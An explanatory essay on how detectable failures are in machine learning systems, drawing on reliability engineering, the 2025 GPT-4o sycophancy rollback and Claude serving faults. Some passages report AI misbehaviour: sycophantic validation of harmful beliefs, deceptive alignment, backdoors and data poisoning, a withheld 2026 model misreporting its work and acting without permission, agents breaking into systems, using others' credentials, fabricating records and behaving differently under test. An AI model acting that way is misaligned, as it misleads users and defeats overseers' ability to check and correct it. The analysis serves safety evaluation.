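# Observable and unobservable failures in machine learning systems

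## What makes a failure observable

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Its failures differ in how easily people can detect them. Some stop the program and raise an alarm. Others leave evidence in a log that nobody reads, and some look the same as correct operation to everyone whose job is to check. People can repair and count only the failures they find, so a short list of known failures may mean that the system is reliable or that its owners have poor checks.

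The same fault can lead to a crash or to a fluent wrong answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant program that gathered notes every night and used a language model to look for themes in them. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. If the job had stopped there, its owner would have seen the crash and an error message. But a logging function wrote the error message where the next step expected data, so the language model received error codes instead of notes. It produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the program sent this to the owner as a routine digest. No alarm went off, and the automated tests all passed.

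Anyone can detect a crash, but a reader can detect the false digest only if they know, or bother to look up, whether Hugging Face was in trouble that week.

### Observer, evidence and time

A **failure** is an output or action that departs from what the system was meant to do, whether or not anyone notices. Whether a failure is observable depends on the **observer**, the person or process tasked with detecting it, and on that observer's skill and evidence. The observer may be a user, an operator, an auditor or an automated check. A failure is **observable** if the specified observer can distinguish it from correct operation using the available evidence, and **unobservable** otherwise. An observable failure that nobody has detected is also an **unobserved failure**.

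Whether a failure is observable depends largely on the evidence available to the observer. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York attorney submitted a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. An invented case name has the same form as a real one, so an attorney who only reads the brief cannot observe the failure. The same attorney could observe it within minutes by checking the same brief against a legal database. The database supplies the **ground truth**, the correct answer or real outcome against which someone judges an output.

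Sometimes the ground truth does not exist yet. Nobody can check a map application's predicted arrival time until the trip is over, and a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment may wait a month or more before the customer disputes it. Until then, even an expert cannot tell a bad prediction from a good one. An observable failure may also become unobservable once an operator deletes a log. The **detection delay** is the time between a failure's start and its detection. It ranged from 13 hours to 60 days in the incidents that Wu documents.

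A **monitor** is a person or program that checks a system's behaviour while it is in use. An **audit** is a planned examination of a system or its records to find failures that routine monitoring has not reported. Both can miss real failures, and **recall** (sensitivity in medical studies) is the share of real failures that a check detects. Both can also raise a **false alarm** by marking a correct output or action as a failure. Recall and false alarms need to be considered together, because a check that marks everything as a failure has perfect recall but is useless. A **silent failure** is one that raises no alarm. It may be unobserved, because nobody looked at evidence that would have revealed it, or unobservable, because no such evidence existed.

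For any failure, a practical question is who could have detected it, with what evidence, and when. Engineers worked on parts of that question long before language models existed.

### Failures that a system signals

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for computer reliability, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programmer's slip. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure occurs only when the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure, for example because the program overwrites the wrong number before using it.

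Correct service here means service that fulfils the system's function, which may differ from the written specification, so a program can follow its specification exactly and still fail. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, through its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all. This was a marginal problem in 2004, but it is the normal case in machine learning, because nobody has a complete specification of a good summary or sound advice.

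On detectability, they divide failures into signalled and unsignalled. Many systems contain mechanisms that check whether the service is correct. When such a mechanism detects a loss of service and warns the user, the failure is signalled; otherwise it is unsignalled. The mechanism can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss. (One term invites confusion. In this vocabulary a "silent failure" is a system that delivers nothing at all, such as a computer that stops sending messages. Wu's false digest, which arrived on schedule, would not count.)

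This division is coarse for language models because it depends only on whether the system itself raises an alarm. A wrong answer that any user would recognize and one that no expert could fault are both unsignalled. The paper calls a failure inconsistent when some of a system's users perceive incorrect service and others perceive correct service, but it does not connect this idea with detectability.

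### Detection as a rate

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to act in an emergency, such as a valve that closes when gas leaks. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sorts failures by whether they are dangerous and whether they are detected. A dangerous failure can leave the equipment unable to act in an emergency. Engineers worry most about dangerous undetected failures, because a valve that is stuck open looks the same as a valve that is open because there is no leak.

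The standard turns detection into a number, the diagnostic coverage:

DC = λDD / λD

Diagnostic coverage is the ratio λDD/λD, where λD is the rate of dangerous failures and λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostic tests detect. Rausand notes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that this ratio is also the probability that diagnostic testing will detect a failure, given that the failure has occurred. Diagnostic coverage is therefore recall when the observer is the system's own self-test.

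The share of failures counted as detected depends on which observers are included. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, also counts failures as detected if staff happen to notice them between scheduled tests. Suppose a type of gas detector suffers ten dangerous failures per million hours of operation. Self-tests detect six of them, and staff notice two more. Diagnostic coverage is then 60% under IEC 61508, while coverage in SINTEF's wider sense is 80%.

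The other two failures per million hours stay hidden until a technician tests the detector by hand. If that happens once a year, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average, or about 4,380 hours. The detector is then out of action without anyone knowing about 0.9% of the time (2/1,000,000 × 4,380). On an unmanned platform, where no staff walk past, four failures per million hours stay hidden, so the figure doubles to about 1.8% even though the detector is the same and fails just as often.

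Some failures also go undetected in the yearly test. A technician may test a gas detector by feeding test gas through a special port. If dirt has blocked the main ports, the detector will pass the test but miss a real leak. SINTEF calls these "test independent failures" and gives them a separate term in its calculation, because only a real demand on the equipment reveals them, which is too late according to the handbook.

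The terminology in this field can mislead outsiders. Rausand uses two words for the same class of failures, "undetected" when classifying them and "undetectable" when listing their rates. This does little harm where everyone knows that the observer is the diagnostic test. But a chatbot's observer might be a user, a log scanner or a team of specialists, and a failure that nobody has detected calls for a different response from one that nobody could detect.

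Coverage is also hard to compute because engineers need the rate of all dangerous failures, including those the self-test misses. Hand tests and records of real emergencies provide an independent but imperfect source of ground truth. Even with these sources, SINTEF says that manufacturers often predict failure rates a factor of ten or more below what operators have experienced, and it lists over-optimistic coverage estimates among the reasons. The owner of a language model usually has no yearly test that would show which of last year's answers were wrong.

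### When two observers disagree

A cloud provider runs so many machines that some are always breaking, so it relies on automatic detectors to find the broken ones and replace them. Drawing on incidents at Microsoft's Azure service, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) argue in *Gray Failure* that the most troublesome breakdowns are the ones the detectors miss. A typical detector listens for a heartbeat, a regular message by which a component reports that it is running. If the part of the program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps going, the detector reports that the component is healthy even though the customer gets no service.

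Their definition of gray failure involves two observers. One is part of the system and is responsible for triggering repairs. The other is the "app", meaning anything or anyone that uses the system. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the system's observer finds it healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability. When both find a problem, repair follows soon. When only the system's observer finds one, it may be a false alarm; if it is real, staff can often fix it before it affects any user.

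In one Azure case, some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost most of their network connection, for instance through a driver bug. The detector received their heartbeats by an internal route through the physical host that bypassed the broken connection, so it kept recording the machines as healthy until customers complained. Counters inside the virtual machines had shown network traffic falling soon after the trouble began, but the detector did not receive that data.

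Huang and colleagues also describe how such failures develop. When a program slowly leaks memory, the problem is at first latent and affects neither the applications nor the detector's readings. Then applications begin to suffer while the detector still reports that the machine is healthy. Eventually the machine goes down and the detector registers it. At first no one observes the failure, then users do, and finally so do the people who can repair it, although the failure itself changes little except in severity.

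The definition has an important gap when applied to AI. If neither the app nor the system's observer finds a problem, the paper counts the case as no failure, apart from minor latent ones. That is reasonable for a disk, because a program will detect that it cannot read its files, but a person reading a well-written false report may not notice that it is false. Wu coins the term "fail-plausible" for systems that turn an internal error into coherent false output. The user receives what looks like good service, and both the user and the observer wrongly conclude that nothing has failed.

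In Wu's system, a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, far more than the automated tests did. This suggests that an attentive reader can often observe plausible falsehoods, although the figure comes from one system with one operator and excludes failures still undetected when the study ended.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) uses the same contrast to classify failures in gateways, the software that passes requests between an application and several AI providers. A loud failure produces a signal in standard monitoring, such as an error code or a crash. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check while the content is wrong. In the paper's main example, two processes updated the same conversation at once, and the later write erased the earlier one. Parts of the conversation disappeared from what the model received, and its answers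 got slightly worse, but every request still returned the success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be running a benchmark of whether the model kept a consistent persona, and the scores dropped when traffic was heavy.

The paper also argues that detectability almost entirely determines severity, so that the worst failures are the silent ones. The evidence is thin. Two of the five failures it catalogues are silent, and one of the other three caused a quarter of all requests in a test run to fail permanently. A silent failure has longer to do damage, but how much it does depends on what the system is for.

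### Failures that testing never meets

The discussion so far concerns systems in use. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper used the same terms for a different distinction, based on whether developers can encounter a failure during training and development. Observable failures are those they can encounter on the training data, on the test data, under some kinds of attack, or on anything else they might think to try. Developers will not encounter unobservable failures during training and development, so they get no feedback on them and cannot find and fix them in the usual way. Casper therefore regards unobservable failures as the harder part of making AI safe, and he classifies possible remedies for them.

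He lists four kinds of unobservable failure:

- A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, perhaps too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gets it wrong. Casper includes only some of these, since developers can search for others themselves.
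- Misgeneralization occurs when a model has learned a rule that fits its training data and leads to the wrong behaviour under new conditions.
- Deceptive alignment describes a model with goals its developers did not intend, which behaves well during training in order to avoid correction and would act differently later.

This scheme counts a failure as observable if it will occur before release, where the developer can see it. Whether people can recognise a failure when it occurs in use is a separate question, so the same failure can be observable in one sense but not the other.

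The invented court decisions are an observable failure under Casper's division, because a tester who asks a model for precedents and looks each one up will find the failure in an afternoon. An attorney who has the brief but no database cannot detect it. A trojan that makes a chatbot insult anyone who types a certain rare phrase is unobservable under the same division, because no tester types the phrase. The first customer who types it, however, will know immediately that something is wrong.

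The 2004 vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues helps explain the mismatch. Until its trigger arrives, a trojan is what they call a dormant fault, a cause that is present but has not yet produced an error, so there is no failure to detect. Casper's division sorts possible failures by whether testing will trigger them, while the definitions given earlier sort actual failures by whether an observer can recognise them. Developers need both, because a test that triggers a failure is of little use if nobody can tell that the result is bad. Casper also notes that bad behaviour may lie in a whole course of action and not show in any single output.

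His wording allows some failures to fit both classes. Observable failures are those that developers *can* encounter, and unobservable failures are those that they *will not* encounter. A failure that developers missed in testing, but would have found with longer testing, fits both descriptions. The class of such a failure depends on the testing budget as well as on the model.

### What evidence counts as available

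Bajaj offers a formal definition that makes the evidence explicit. Let s be the state of the system, and let M be the set of measurements now in place, M1 to Mn. These might include error rates, alerts, benchmark scores or, during training, the loss (a number that falls as the model fits its training objective better). Each measurement has a reference distribution, which is the spread of values it gives when the system is working. Detectability is then a function with two values:

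δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one Mi(s) falls outside its reference distribution

δ(s, M) = 0 if none does

When a system s is failing but δ(s, M) = 0, every measurement in M looks normal, within some tolerance. She calls this evaluation blindness. As long as M stays the same, the detection delay is infinite. The failure becomes visible when someone adds a measurement, when the harm produces a signal outside M, or when a person reviews the outputs directly.

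Bajaj then introduces a larger set, M∗, which contains every measurement someone could construct from the system's available signals. Blindness is *incidental* if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M∗) = 1, meaning that a suitable monitor is possible but nobody has installed it. It is *structural* if δ(s, M∗) = 0, meaning that no function of the available signals would reveal the failure. Installing the missing monitor fixes incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a new kind of measurement.

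The definition is useful because two people who disagree about whether a failure was detectable can compare their lists of measurements, and may find that they disagree only about what belongs on those lists. It also connects to the rates above, since the average of δ over all failures of some kind is the recall of the monitoring as a whole. However, it leaves out false alarms and the observer's skill.

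Bajaj's leading example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The training method, called GRPO, rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. To correct that penalty, the program should divide the probability the current model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability the reference model gives it. According to Bajaj, under one setting the program instead used the average of these ratios over the whole sequence. If three tokens have ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average is 1, and the program treats all three as if both models gave them the same probability.

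Training looked normal. The loss fell, the reward rose and the benchmark scores were plausible. The error came to light when a contributor compared the code with the published specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3. (The title under which Bajaj cites the correction describes the replacement the other way round, per-token ratio to average, so the direction of the bug is uncertain. The argument about evidence does not depend on it.)

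She classes this blindness as structural because no measurement during training could have flagged the problem without comparison to an outside specification. But by her definition, blindness is structural only if *no* function of the available signals reveals the failure, and the program could compute the ratio for each token from the signals it had. Her summary of the case lists an audit of the per-token ratios as one way to detect the bug. Comparing those ratios with the values the program was using would have revealed the discrepancy. On that reading, δ(s, M∗) = 1 and the blindness was incidental.

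A defender could reply that only someone who already knew the right formula would think to run such an audit, and that this knowledge lies outside the system. This helps explain why the bug was hard to find, but it concerns what the observer knew, and both the formula and the code were public. One could also restrict "available" to the loss, the reward and the benchmark scores. That would make the failure structural, but it would also make M∗ the same as M, so every undetected failure would be structural.

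Huang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between gray failures that arise because the observer works badly and those that arise because each component has information about only part of the system. They regard only the second kind as intrinsic, but they still propose to detect it by pooling observations from many components, which together may reveal a failure that no single component can.

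Calling a failure "unobservable" is incomplete without stating what evidence is available. Some failures remain unobservable no matter how much evidence is added. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid it, and more logging cannot recover the answer. Many others are unobservable only to the people and tools now looking for them, and remain so until someone investigates more thoroughly.

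### Sorting by cause

Most lists of AI failures sort them by what went wrong rather than by whether they can be observed. A well-known example is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard. It separates intentional failures, in which an adversary sets out to subvert the system, from unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Its summary lists eleven intentional failures, including poisoned training data, stolen models and backdoors. The six unintentional ones include incomplete testing and distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those under which developers tested the system.

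Engineers can use a list like this to find threats before release, and lawyers can use it to ask who is responsible. Microsoft changed its development process to include such a review. But the cause of a failure does not determine whether anyone can detect it, and one entry may include both obvious failures and hidden ones. Under poisoning, the paper describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from what users wrote to it, which allowed them to corrupt its later conversations. Anyone who read its posts could see the result. The other example is a program that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When researchers contaminated 8% of its training data, the doses for half of the patients changed by about 75%. A clinician would see only a number, and would need some independent idea of the right dose to question it.

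An investigator can still use the cause of a failure to judge where evidence is likely to be. Siva Kumar and colleagues record for each attack whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules on access. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker breaks none of these rules, because they only send the system data or queries, as any user might. A security team that searches its logs for unauthorised access will find nothing in those cases. To detect the attacks, it would have to examine the queries or the model's answers.

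### Observed, unobserved and unobservable

Observable and unobservable failures can each be intentional or unintentional, and each can have different technical origins. A failure is observable or unobservable to a specific observer, so it can change class even if the system stays the same.

| Class | Can the named observer tell it from correct operation? | Has anyone detected it? | Example | What would change its class |
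|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Yes | Yes | A virtual machine loses its network connection, and the customer reports it | Nothing, for this observer |
| Unobserved | Yes, with the evidence available | No | A gateway erases parts of a conversation, and an engineer who could read the stored history does not | Someone examines the evidence, or the evidence disappears |
| Unobservable | No, with the evidence available | Not this observer | A gas detector with blocked main ports passes a technician's test through the special port | New evidence, a different observer or, for some predictions, the passage of time |

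## ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. The public noticed the flattery almost at once. OpenAI had run several kinds of tests before release, but none led it to hold back the update.

The usual word for this behaviour is **sycophancy**. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Researchers at first measured a narrower behaviour, agreement with explicit claims, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, add what they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, views and self-image. A model can flatter a user in this way while contradicting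 them, as when a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model answers that they did what was right for them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update failed by OpenAI's own standard as well as its critics'.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they were sure the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

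The detection delay was about three days, counted from when the first users received the update. That is short, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What the checks measured

The new version generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage. These users seemed to like it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, four employees said that people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return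 to it daily.

Expert staff also talked to the model at length, which the company internally called a "vibe check". Accounts of what they found differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against release. If that is right, competent observers detected the failure before any member of the public complained, and the mistake was the decision to release the model. Even in OpenAI's milder account, some testers had noticed a trace of the problem.

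The release process included no evaluation of sycophancy, so nobody had a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. Several sycophancy tests had already been published. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a survey, traces them to 2023 work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Because such tests were available, the blindness to the problem was incidental in Bajaj's terms.

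Managers had to choose between favourable figures and the misgivings of a few experts. OpenAI said they launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later called that decision wrong. The Decoder is more critical and says that management wanted the engagement.

### How training could favour flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

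OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, a user shares a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries 20% of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change shifts another 20 points of weight from the main signal to approval, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Testing either change separately would not have revealed the problem, because the honest reply would still have scored higher.

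This remains a hypothesis because OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

If rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings made it flattering, the A/B test was a poor check for that fault. The test also measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and return visits, so a model that had learned to win approval without deserving it would do well in both training and the test.

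### Why the public could see it

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so users had little reason to look for a change. They noticed the flattery anyway because it was part of the default personality and appeared in ordinary conversations, and because many of them had used the previous version only days before and could compare the two.

Often a single reply was enough to reveal the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. Readers could judge that answer without consulting a database or a medical record. People posted such examples publicly, and by April 30 the software developer Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

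The participants in the A/B test had presumably received similar replies. But OpenAI looked at their reactions in aggregate, where a flattering answer that pleased its reader counted as a success. Someone who reads a stranger's screenshot, however, has no stake in the praise and can see how odd it looks.

### Users who welcomed the praise

Users who enjoy being told they are right are unlikely to complain, and a search of conversations for signs of annoyance would miss them too. A hint of this came in March 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders reported incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's reprint (2025) of the Times investigation.

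Experiments suggest that such users are poorly placed to detect the problem. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In a later experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their conduct. Those who used the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

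In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the approving version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They apparently mistook its flattery for candid advice, since they described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the disapproving version that way.

The design weakens the result on preference because the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may reflect a dislike of condemnation rather than a taste for flattery. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, since the researchers had only the participant's side.

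In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used a fairer comparison. They tested the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four conditions: with instructions to be objective but respectful, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic, and with no extra instructions. A simulated user then argued repeatedly against the model's answers to factual questions.

| Instructions | Accuracy when the user keeps objecting | Agreement with users' stated views on one benchmark |
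|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| None (baseline) | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% |

Nearly 400 people then used these assistants, about half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the strongly sycophantic assistant did not differ significantly, even though the sycophantic one gave up almost every true answer under pressure. However, participants had little chance to notice factual errors in a chat about a topic like the four-day working week. The study also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, so the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured in personal disputes may not extend to every task.

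Personal advice often has no ground truth, and a single approving reply may be sound. An auditor can still test for sycophancy by describing the same conflict to the model twice, once from each side. If the model tells both people that they were not at fault, at least one of the answers is suspect, and the auditor does not need to know which. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that favouring both sides requires inconsistent moral judgments. The user sees only one of the two conversations and so cannot observe the failure, but an auditor who has both can.

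According to the same work, two sycophancy benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT, ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, and the least on ELEPHANT, which tests validation of the user. A company could therefore add a sycophancy test to its release process and still miss the kind of sycophancy its users encounter.

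Comparing the update with the previous version helped the public a great deal, but it could reveal only what had changed. For one experiment, Cheng and colleagues picked four disputes in which GPT-4o had sided with a poster whom the forum blamed, and they used the version from November 2024, five months before the update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, likewise says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. The rollback removed the increase but not what the older version already did, which had set off no comparable outcry.

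### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early and give feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

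OpenAI's commitment to let testers' doubts block a launch matters most here. New evaluations catch the faults they were built to detect, but testers might notice one that nobody has identified yet. This will only help if managers are willing to call off a launch because of those doubts.

### A model held back in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. According to a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was better at persisting with difficult work, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety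 systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

In this case the tests covered the property that failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the predecessor, lists tests of deception in coding and of behaviour when a search tool is broken. An evaluator who has broken the tool on purpose knows that any claim to have searched successfully is false, while a customer may have no reason to doubt it. False reports of work done are probably harder for users to recognise than gushing praise, but OpenAI caught them earlier because its testers had evidence that users lack.

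Better tests explain only part of the difference. In 2025 managers overruled some testers who had doubts, whereas a poor result in 2026 stopped the launch. OpenAI had reason to be stricter by then, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts slower releases as a result.

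The two cases don't show whether OpenAI's tests now catch most failures. That depends on the tests' recall, and nobody knows how many failures both the 2025 and the 2026 tests missed. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also removed one way to learn more, because the public couldn't find failures the tests had overlooked or show that the tests had exaggerated the problem.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges much of this. The company's fixed tests cover kinds of failure that someone has already identified, its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents to look for new kinds of failure, and they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one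 study, OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so test scores can make models look worse than they are in real use, as well as better.

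## Software faults that left the checks passing

Faults in the software that runs a model can be much harder to notice than the flattery in ChatGPT, which changed the tone of ordinary replies. A language model's answers to the same question vary, and some are poor even when the software is working, so a user who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether anything has broken. In August and September 2025, three such faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. The shortest lasted eight days and the longest about a month, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect any of them.

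### Three faults in running Claude

Anthropic runs many copies of each model on servers with three different kinds of chip. A program called a load balancer spreads requests across these servers. The server that receives a request generates the answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, discards the very unlikely ones and picks one of the rest at random. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one fault was in how requests were routed and two were in how tokens were chosen.

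The routing fault began on August 5. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming feature that would let Claude Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens at once. By mistake, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers and got worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

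On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

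The other token fault involved the approximate search that the TPU servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Such a search may misjudge candidates near the bottom of the list with little effect, but it should never lose the top one. In December 2024 engineers found that the top token sometimes vanished because parts of the program compared probabilities at different precision. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4009 differ at 32 bits but round to the same number in the 16-bit format the servers used, so the parts could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they released code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

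The workaround had also been masking a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Once the workaround was removed, the approximate search sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the compiler bug had been a dormant fault. Its effects appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so looking for the bug could hide it. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, and it has since moved to an exact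 search.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases the change to a small group. Anthropic says these checks missed faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code and the model then repairs it, a benchmark that scores the finished program records a success.

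Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which random variation can hide a real fault. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. The score then varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, four questions are affected, and failing all four would lower the score by at most 0.8 points. If 16% of requests are misrouted, 80 questions are affected. If a tenth of those answers change from right to wrong, the score falls by 1.6 points, which is still less than one standard deviation.

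Twenty such runs would cut the noise to 0.4 points and make a 1.6-point loss clear. The failure was therefore observable with more measurement, provided the test questions went through the same load balancer as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing fault, which suggests that its earlier evaluations covered this route poorly or not at all.

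Some faults also appear only under load. Pandey and Singh found that the fault that erased parts of conversations had almost no effect with five simultaneous sessions, but with a hundred, only about 28% of conversations kept their continuity. A developer who tests with a few sessions would see a working system, just as an engineer who tested Claude with the wrong batch size would have missed the compiler bug.

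People notice failures far sooner when they produce error messages. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows a public notice six minutes later. In the worst hour of August 2025, a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but each still received an answer, so there were no errors to count.

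### How users' reports led to the faults

Some users complained in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. Complaints jumped on August 29, but engineers did not connect the increase with that day's load balancing change, because the change was standard and the engineers had no clear way to match complaints with recent releases.

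The overlap made diagnosis harder. One Sonnet 4 user might get dull answers all afternoon while another got a stray Thai word. A third, who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, would probably notice nothing, since misrouting there never exceeded 0.18% of requests. Each complaint could be accurate, yet together they would look like random decline. A partial repair may have added to the confusion. In a notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until August 28, and that it had rolled back the software release responsible. The dates match those of the stray-token fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

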